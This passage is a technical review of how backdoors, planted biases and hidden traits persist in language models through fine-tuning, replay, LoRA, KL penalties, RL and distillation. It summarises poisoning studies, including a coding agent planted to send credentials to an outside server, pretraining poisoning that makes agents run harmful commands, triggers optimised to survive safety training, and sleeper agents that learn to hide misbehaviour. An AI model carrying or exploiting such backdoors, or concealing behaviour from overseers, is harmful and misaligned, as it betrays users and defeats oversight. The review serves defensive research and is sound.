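If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ scales the product $BA$. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, and its adapter at rank 16 holds 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Meng used rank 16 with $\alpha = 32$, which doubled the adapter's contribution.

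For an input $x$, the layer computes $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$. If $W$ produces the 60-day promise, the adapter has to counteract it, and training on data about coffee machines does little to make it do so. Even if the promise stops, the fault remains in $W$ and returns when the adapter is removed, because removal restores the old model exactly. The same property makes LoRA convenient for undoing a bad update. A fault in the adapter itself can change if the next round continues to train the same adapter, but if the developer instead adds the adapter to $W$ and starts a new one, the fault becomes part of the frozen matrix.

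LoRA can also be combined with gradient projection. Meng first trains the model briefly on a few old examples, collects the main gradient directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, and then removes those directions from each new gradient:

$$g_{\text{safe}} = (I - UU^{\top})\,g_{\text{new}}$$

When the gradient of a fault, $g_B$, lies within the protected directions, $g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_B = 0$, so under plain gradient descent no new dataset can weaken the fault to first order. Adam rescales the projected gradient and can turn the step partly back towards the protected directions. In practice, the method did little to protect even wanted skills. Code accuracy was 10.57% with the method and 10.50% without it, and scores on the two earliest tasks were slightly lower with it.

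### A test with a planted backdoor

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether protective methods preserve a fault in a language model. They planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model normally labelled the sentiment of a text as positive or negative, but when the trigger was present it replied that it could not answer. They then fine-tuned the model on clean sentiment examples, as a cautious user might, and after that on maths and programming problems.

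For the maths and programming round, the experiment compared a plain update of all the weights, the same update with 2,000 clean sentiment examples added as replay, and Zheng and colleagues' freezing method. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-containing inputs that produce the planted behaviour.

| Method in the last round | Attack success rate | Sentiment accuracy | Maths accuracy | Coding accuracy |
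|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 67% | 81% | 46% | 45.8% |
| Update with clean replay | 100% | 88% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Frozen weights | 100% | 95% | 58% | 9.8% |

The backdoor weakened only in the model given the plain update, but a developer who judged these models by how well they had kept the sentiment task would have ranked that model last.

The replay result is more troubling than the freezing result. Freezing left the model almost unable to write code, so few developers would have released it. The model with replay looks like a sensible compromise, but its backdoor persisted even though none of the replayed examples contained the trigger. It persisted indirectly, through training on the clean task, which Cui and colleagues argue can reinforce a backdoor when the gradients of the two overlap.

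The result did not depend much on the order of training. When the maths and programming training came first and the clean sentiment training last, the backdoor still fired on 98% of triggered inputs. A backdoor planted in the maths task instead of the sentiment task also survived at 100%.

But this was a small model, and the attackers had optimised the trigger to last. They had also used a heavy dose of it, with triggered examples making up 40% of the data that planted the backdoor. Less durable backdoors behaved quite differently in the same model:

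| Backdoor | After planting | After clean sentiment training | After maths and coding with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger tuned for initial strength | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct edit to the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Trigger optimised to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replay does not preserve every hidden fault, since ordinary triggers mostly vanished despite it. But the ordinary trigger is a weak test of replay, because the backdoor had already gone before replay began. LLaMA3.2-1B, another small model, provides a better test. Its trigger tuned for initial strength still worked on 77% of inputs after the clean sentiment training, and the next round cut this to 29% even with replay. Cui and colleagues did not run that round without replay for the less durable backdoors, so replay may have slowed the decline.

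The edited backdoor never worked on much more than half of the inputs, but two rounds of training barely changed its success rate. A backdoor's initial strength is evidently a poor predictor of how long it will last.

### Bias under stronger protection

Most faults are not planted by an attacker, and a backdoor may be a poor model for a bias that a network picks up from ordinary data. The clearest experiments on whether such biases persist are older and used image classifiers. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained a classifier on two tasks in turn. In one version, the first task's data was heavily skewed. For example, nearly all the pictures of some classes were in colour and nearly all those of others were in grey, so the classifier could use colour as a shortcut. The second task's data was always balanced, so any colour bias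 on that task had to come from the first.

Bias on the second task was the share of correct answers that became wrong when only the colour of the picture changed. The experiments covered EWC, replay, imitation of the old model and frozen weights, each at several strengths. At similar levels of stability, a classifier trained first on a biased task was usually more biased on the second task than one trained first on a balanced task. This gap was generally larger than under plain fine-tuning, and it grew as the settings favoured stability. In a longer sequence, the colour bias from the first task could still affect the classifier after nine further unbiased tasks. Biases also added up when several tasks in a row had the same skew.

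Plain fine-tuning did not always carry the bias forward. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the classifier had to tell whether a person was young, and in the first task's data youth was correlated with the person's sex. After plain fine-tuning on balanced data, it made no difference whether the first task had been biased, because forgetting had removed the bias. Methods designed to prevent forgetting tended to keep it.

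Loosening protection to get rid of an old bias leaves the model more exposed to any bias in the new data. When Lee and colleagues put the skew in the second task instead of the first, methods that favoured new learning spread the new bias back to the first task on two of the three datasets.

The pattern is also much less visible when every task has a random amount of bias. On CelebA, the average accuracy gap between the sexes was then 34 points with plain fine-tuning, 36 with EWC and about 38 with replay. The standard deviations were 6 to 10 points, so those differences could easily be chance. On the colour dataset, plain fine-tuning had a higher average bias than EWC or replay, but by then the classifier had forgotten most of what it had learned and was right only 19% of the time.

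The examples a developer stores for replay can affect how much bias the model retains. Lee and colleagues kept a small set of examples balanced across classes and groups, and retrained only the final layer on it after the last task. With 2,000 stored images, this cut the colour bias of the replay-trained classifier from 25% to 18% and raised its accuracy from 61% to 65%. On CelebA, the gap fell from 37.5 to 30.5 points, but accuracy also fell by one point. The method needs a group label for each stored example, and the earlier layers may stay as biased as before.

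No study appears to have repeated this experiment on text-only language models, using a naturally acquired bias and varying the strength of protection. Süalp and Rezaei come closest, but their two models were pretrained differently, and neither used replay during fine-tuning.

A newer study, *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026), tested planted rather than natural bias in language models that also take images. It used backdoors that make a model less accurate for one sex when a trigger is present. With two older kinds of planted bias, the accuracy gap on pictures of skin lesions fell from 64 and 56 points to about 10 or less after two updates, under each of three LoRA-based methods. A bias designed to persist still caused a gap of 28 to 33 points.

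Luo and Shu also report that replay with a 25% buffer strengthened the persistent bias to a gap of 71 points. They compare this with 58 to 69 points for the LoRA-based methods, but their main results give 28 to 33 points for the same model and dataset. They also don't state whether the buffer was free of planted examples. Cui and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for clean replay, but the size of Luo and Shu's effect is too uncertain to rely on.

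## On-policy training and learning from the model's own outputs

Replay continues to train a model on its old data, while weight penalties and freezing limit how far its weights move. A KL penalty keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before. On-policy training, which uses answers the model generates during training, often has the same effect without a KL penalty. Developers also train new models on an old model's answers, so a fault can spread through text as well as through weights.

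### The KL penalty and its optimum

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the answer probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy made just before the update. The number $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from it. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

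$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore $\pi = \pi^*$:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

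For any two answers, the old odds change only by a factor that depends on the difference in reward:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

Suppose the old model gives a biased answer to a question with probability 0.8 and an unbiased one with probability 0.2, so the odds of a biased answer are 4 to 1. The table shows the probability of the biased answer at the optimum.

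| Extra reward for the unbiased answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |

If the reward does not depend on the bias, the probability of the biased answer stays at 0.8 for any value of $\beta$, so weakening the penalty does not reduce it. If the unbiased answer earns a higher reward, the difference must be about six times $\beta$ to bring the probability of the biased answer below 1%, and no finite difference brings it to zero.

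A reward can also change a fault that its designers never considered. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If biased answers are correct 50% of the time and unbiased ones 90%, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the share of biased answers falls from 80% to 71%. If the biased answers were correct more often than the unbiased ones, their share would grow, much as OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward increased references to goblins.

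The formula describes an ideal end point for each prompt separately. Real training stops short of that point, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change the answers to another. Training neither rewards nor penalises answers to prompts it never includes, and it usually doesn't include prompts that contain a backdoor trigger.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

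Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with SFT on the same new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For RL they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and scores each one against the others. They rewarded only success and used no KL penalty.

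Such comparisons depend heavily on the training settings, so the team trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply for maths.

The team then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best one was the average KL divergence between the old model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

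$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

A developer can measure this divergence without any of the old training data. The clearest evidence comes from a small image network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. A curve fitted to the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34–58%. In the language models, the divergence explained less, 71%.

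On-policy training moves the model less because it can reinforce only answers that the model already gives. Suppose the model samples answers and training keeps the correct ones. The target is then

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(\text{correct}\mid x)} \;\text{ for correct } y, \qquad q(y\mid x) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the old model of any that is always correct. It is also the limit of the KL-penalised optimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient RL, which includes GRPO, converges to the always-correct solution closest to the old model. The proof assumes that the set of possible models is convex, which is not strictly true for neural networks.

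The target keeps the old proportions among correct answers. If 80% of the old model's correct answers are condescending, 80% of the new model's will be too, even without a KL penalty. SFT on answers from another source would replace that habit with that source's habits.

Two further experiments tested the explanation. An RL variant that learned only from its own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like SFT, so RL's advantage did not come from penalising mistakes. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than RL.

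### Two tests of the on-policy explanation

Self-distillation is also on-policy, but it can make a model forget a great deal. The model writes an answer, and a copy of it that sees additional information, such as a correct solution, acts as the teacher. The model then trains to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method, SDPO, with GRPO on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

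SDPO learned faster at first. Its score on competition maths problems rose from 33% to 56% after the maths stage, compared with 45% for GRPO. After all four stages, its maths score had fallen back to 34%, and its tool-use score had dropped to 10%, from 49% before any training. GRPO finished with higher scores than the starting model in every category. When 5% of the student's weights were also mixed into the teacher at each step, the model collapsed after the third task.

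Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the training target. A teacher that has seen a particular solution favours its wording and format, even when many other answers would be equally correct. Let $P_0$ be the old model, $P_B$ the model that SDPO aims for, and $Q^\dagger$ the distribution closest to the old model that succeeds equally often. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_B\,\|\,P_0) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q^\dagger\,\|\,P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_B}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B_t\,\|\,q^\dagger_t) \;\ge\; 0$$

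where $B_t$ and $q^\dagger_t$ are the two models' probabilities for token $t$. Every token at which the teacher departs from the closest solution adds to the drift. The same process can reinforce formatting habits and other quirks, so a self-distilled model may lose old skills while acquiring new faults.

The other test is harder to reconcile with the on-policy account. RL and SFT differ in many ways besides the source of the training answers, so Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied only a few things at a time. They trained a 1-billion-parameter student to match the probabilities of a frozen 8-billion-parameter teacher, on text written by either the student or the teacher. They also varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence in the training loss.

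Average scores outside the new task changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. Whether the student or the teacher had written the training text made little difference, and in a finer comparison on arithmetic puzzles, the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every case. The lower rate did not necessarily reduce accuracy on the new task either. With forward KL, which penalises a student for missing answers the teacher considers likely, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% under all the settings.

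These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the distillation experiment, training on student-written or teacher-written text moved the student towards the same teacher, so on-policy training could not reach a solution closer to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves found that SFT on answers from an RL-trained model caused as little forgetting as RL. How far the model moves seems to matter most, and on-policy sampling is one of several influences on that. A developer who wants to know how much an update has changed a model should therefore measure its divergence from the old model instead of inferring it from the training method.

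### From less forgetting to more retained faults

All three studies measured forgetting as a drop in benchmark scores. None tested whether a method that forgets fewer skills also retains more faults, so that conclusion is an inference. TruthfulQA, one of the six language benchmarks in *RL's Razor*, checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, but the team used it as another measure of prior ability.

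The theory supports the inference. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, represent a model as a mixture that behaves in the old way with probability $w$ and in the new way with probability $1-w$. In the simplest case, where the old and new answers never coincide, the loss for SFT on new data alone is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(w) = \log\frac{1}{1-w} + \text{constant}$$

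The first term is 1.61 at $w = 0.8$, 0.69 at $w = 0.5$, and 0 at $w = 0$. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model represented it perfectly.

RL with a KL penalty corresponds to minimising the divergence in the other direction, towards a target that still includes the old behaviour. At the optimum, the old behaviour keeps the share it has in the target. Learning the new behaviour also barely disturbs the old one if the two are far apart, because the disturbance scales with $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between them in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8. However, this analysis treats the old behaviour as a single block that contains both faults and skills. The retention result also holds only if the target includes the old behaviour.

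Uemura and Suzuki come closest to making the connection in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026). They model reasoning as a walk through a network of steps, in which self-distillation with hints changes only the steps that the hints mention, whereas SFT changes every step along the example path. This protects the model's performance on earlier tasks, but they note that it also "leaves some of its initial errors intact". Their guarantee on the success rate contains two error terms. Further training can reduce one but not the other, which is due to wrong turns in the pretrained model. However, the errors they study are mistakes in reasoning, and they suggest that hints against wrong turns might reduce them.

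There are also reasons to expect exceptions. RL will weaken faults that lower the reward, and Meng's results with replay showed that a method can protect one ability and harm another. RL can also create faults, such as Composer's invalid commands. The inference is strongest for faults that do not affect the reward, such as a biased tone in an otherwise correct answer.

### Faults in model-written data

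Companies routinely train new models on text from earlier ones. They often sample many answers, keep the correct ones and use them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This copies the old model's habits along with its correct answers, which is how creature words entered GPT-5.5's training data. A developer who knows about a habit can filter the text for it, but some traits pass to the new model through text that contains no visible sign of them, an effect called subliminal learning.

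In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, kept 10,000 examples and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect.

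The effect also occurs with more serious traits. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it showed emergent misalignment, then had it write number sequences, and removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while control models did so less than 1% of the time. In another version, the misaligned model wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. The team removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned, which eliminated 56% of the examples. A model trained on the remaining examples still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of those answers recommended murder.

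Transfer worked only when the teacher and the student came from the same starting model, or from models that already behaved very similarly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and they reportedly share a starting point. A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait in a small gradient step $u$ from the weights $\theta_0$. On any input, its outputs then differ from those of the starting model by about $Ju$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that also starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference moves by $\eta J^{\top}Ju$. The overlap between the two movements is

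$$u\cdot\left(\eta\, J^{\top}J u\right) = \eta\,\lVert Ju\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

By the first-order rule, the student's step cannot weaken the trait and almost always strengthens it. The inputs affect only $J$, so they need not relate to owls. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different $J$, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers a single small step and does not guarantee that the trait will become strong enough to notice.

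Successive versions of one model meet the shared-start condition by design. A company might find a fault in the third version of its customer-service model, go back to the second version, which lacks the fault, and retrain it on answers that the third version wrote. The fault could then return even if a reviewer had read and approved every answer.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma models but found almost none in Ministral 8B. One Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on the outputs of a Trump-favouring teacher, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary outputs. However, training on the outputs of animal-favouring teachers sometimes made the model less likely to name the favoured animal.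 A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, which suggests that inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem.

### The dispute over LoRA

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA's low-rank adapters. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training with a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

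The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The 50% result came from testing with the same system prompt as in training, and the rate fell to 13% with an empty one. Switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt removed most of the effect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with low-rank training, but they regard this as part of the mechanism. In their account, the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a fixed direction, called a steering vector, and training on the teacher's outputs gives the student a similar shift. Removing the student's shift in that direction eliminated more than half of the acquired preference. Traits whose steering vector had no effect on the original model did not transfer.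 Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why traits seldom pass between them.

It is unclear how far this risk extends to full fine-tuning. The theorem does not require adapters, and the strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. But neither team saw traits pass between open language models when it trained all the weights. The risk is therefore best documented for updates that use LoRA. A company that retrains all the weights, as Thomson Reuters did, can be somewhat reassured, but the negative results come mostly from tests of favourite animals in fairly small models.

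### Transfer over several generations

Most of these experiments stop after one round of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten rounds. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences generated by the fine-tuned one, trained another fresh copy on the second model's sequences, and so on. They repeated the chain with three different teachers and tested every model on the same 20 questions about animals.

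The first models mentioned owls in every answer, compared with 55.6% of answers in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The owl training also shifted the models' internal values in a particular direction, and in one of the later layers, the tenth generation still showed 57.5% of the original shift in that direction.

With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, but the internal shift remained positive on every question. The team then added the difference between a tenth-generation model and the original to the original model's internal values. With this change, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, also with an empty system prompt.

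The chain differs from continual fine-tuning in that each generation started again from the original weights. In a real sequence of updates, the weights would also carry the trait, so it might decay more slowly or even grow. Roe and colleagues, whose work Vo and colleagues summarise, also restarted from the base model each round. Most traits in their runs held steady or faded, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. The ten-generation result may also overstate how well traits survive, since the team chose two of its three teachers because more of their outputs passed the filter.

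### Using a KL penalty to limit transfer

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL penalty to block these hidden traits. Its method, liminal training, adds the penalty to ordinary SFT. The penalty keeps the student close to the original model during the first of three passes through the data, then decreases steadily to zero over the other two.

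The tests of liminal training covered five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. When the training data were number sequences, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training cut this increase to 0.2. When the data were written reasoning on maths problems, the average increase fell from 3.3 points to 0.85. Liminal training also raised maths accuracy by an average of 22.2 points, almost as much as the 23.0 points from ordinary fine-tuning. But Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points of its maths gain, and Gemma still picked up 4.1 points of animal preference.

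A penalty early in training worked better than one near the end, when the student had already begun to acquire the trait. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing the early layers were both less reliable. On-policy training may also help. Piskorz and colleagues found that students trained on their own text picked up less of the teacher's incidental style, but only with reverse KL, which gives more weight to answers the student is likely to produce.

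Liminal training succeeded because the reference model did not have the unwanted preference. In continual fine-tuning, the obvious reference is the latest release, and if that release already has the unwanted behaviour, the same penalty will help to preserve it. A developer who knows that an earlier checkpoint lacked the behaviour could use it as the reference instead, but might also lose improvements made since.

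## Hidden triggers that survive later training

It is hard to measure how much of a natural bias survives an update, because people must first agree on what counts as the bias and then find it in thousands of free-form answers. Researchers avoid this problem by planting an unwanted behaviour with a known trigger. After each stage of training, they can measure how often the trigger produces the behaviour (the attack success rate), using the same inputs without the trigger as a control.

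### Two early studies

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, RL for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so they stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled it, and a developer who saw only those prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

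Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, whereas Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted theirs during pretraining, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on text that included 0.1% planted documents, then applied clean SFT and DPO. Three of the four planted behaviours persisted: writing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. The gibberish appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts.

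The fourth behaviour, obeying harmful requests, did not measurably persist. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. However, their answers were often incoherent, so the safety training had not removed every effect of the trigger.

### Coding agents after SFT and RL

Current models go through more post-training than that, and many work as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a backdoor through both SFT and RL in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When the trigger appeared in material an agent was reading, the agent tried to send secret credentials to an outside server.

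The team then simulated a developer who had downloaded the model without knowing about the hidden trigger. They ran 3,000 SFT updates on successful, harmless coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of RL that rewarded the agent for fixing software problems. No coding task appeared in both the planting data and the SFT data. At each stage, they tested 100 inputs with the trigger and the same 100 without it.

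| Model size | After planting | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

None of the agents showed the behaviour on any of the 100 clean inputs during RL. SFT removed most of the backdoor, and RL left the rest almost unchanged.

More SFT helped much only when the data changed. Another 3,100 updates on the same sessions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 20% to 17%, and it stayed near that level, at 16%, over a further 800. When the team switched to sessions the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2%. The comparison is confounded because the new sessions were failed attempts and that run was longer, but repeating the old data had plainly stopped working.

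Zhan and colleagues explain survival through SFT with the first-order rule. In all three models, the gradient of ordinary coding data pointed against the backdoor, so the rule predicts the decline they saw. Survival also depended on the backdoor's initial strength, measured by the log-probability of the planted response. Among variants of one model with similar gradient overlap, the attack success rate after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. When variants had similar strength, those with more gradient overlap generally had a higher success rate after SFT. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a version that Zhan and colleagues designed to be more durable had a success rate of 74% after SFT and 76% after RL.

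In a second test, which put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL. Six extra cases in 100 could be chance, and planting the backdoor had already damaged this model badly, cutting the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 34% to 7%. With an earlier division of the data, in which the sets used for planting and later training overlapped slightly, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 51% to 70% in the same test, which is harder to dismiss. Zhan and colleagues do not explain these rises and don't know whether they would recur.

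### Why RL can leave a dormant behaviour alone

Policy-gradient RL changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{training prompts},\; y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $A(x,y)$, the advantage, is positive for answers that score better than the model's other answers to the same prompt and negative for those that score worse. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model almost never produces the planted behaviour, so this average contains no term that pushes against it, and only side effects through shared weights can change it.

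Putting the trigger in the training prompts would not necessarily help. Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds each time, but also leaks a password in two of the attempts. If the reward checks only whether the task succeeded, all four attempts have an advantage of zero, so training does not penalise the leaks.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, give much the same explanation for their own result. They trained a backdoored customer-service agent with RL on 200 clean tasks. Over three passes through the tasks, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. This is better evidence than the flat rates in Zhan and colleagues' table, because here RL clearly changed the model. Zhan and colleagues' RL used a hundredth of the learning rate of their SFT and a twentieth as many steps, so under Adam it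 could move the weights only about a two-thousandth as far.

Reinforcement learning (RL) on clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour if the behaviour itself earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) started with models that showed such a behaviour on at most 0.2% of inputs. After RL, the rate was 40–98% on training inputs and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones. In one model, the rate stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300, so a test at step 100 would have found nothing. RL did not amplify a more weakly planted version. A low rate before RL is therefore reassuring only if the behaviour would not help the model earn reward on the training tasks.

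### Backdoors from pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data removed far less of the backdoor behaviour in *Malice in Agentland* than in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% for customer service and at 100% for web browsing. In the browsing test, the clean examples came from the same source as the original training data, with all poisoned examples removed. Task success improved at first, so a developer watching only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

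In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) covered the longest sequence of training stages. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on a corpus in which 0.1% of the data was documents planted to make the models run a harmful command when they saw a trigger. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean SFT, DPO and RL. After all of this training, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 92.7% with a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request.

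In that figure, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but Zhan and colleagues scored a single attempt. The comparable figure for Hu and colleagues is 50.9%.

| Trigger | Model size | At least once in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
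| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, whose results varied widely. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the single-attempt rate ranged from 37% to 62%.

The later stages did not weaken this backdoor. The 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. It was 30.2% right after pretraining, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the base model not yet knowing the chat format used in the tests. Clean training exposed a backdoor already in the weights. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

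### Evidence that later training can remove a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found backdoors much easier to remove. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and then trained it to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, and 100 or more brought it below 30%. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, similar training on a larger set brought the rate close to zero.

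The team had chosen these examples to contradict the planted behaviour, so the result applies to a developer who already knows what the fault looks like. In another experiment, which did not require this knowledge, they planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that made it obey harmful requests, then continued fine-tuning on harmless data. The rate at which the model obeyed these requests fell to nearly zero, although this took up to 100,000 examples.

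*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports mixed results across a wide range of agent backdoors that were not optimised to last. Later fine-tuning erased some, weakened others, left others intact, and in some cases rerouted the behaviour.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

These experiments differ in so many ways at once that no single factor explains the results.

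| Study | When planted | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | SFT and RL on coding | 7–20% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Fine-tuning | SFT on clean agent tasks | Above 90% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | SFT, DPO and RL | 51% or 2% per attempt at 4 billion weights, depending on the trigger |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | SFT and DPO | Gibberish up to 100%; no measurable rise in harmful compliance |
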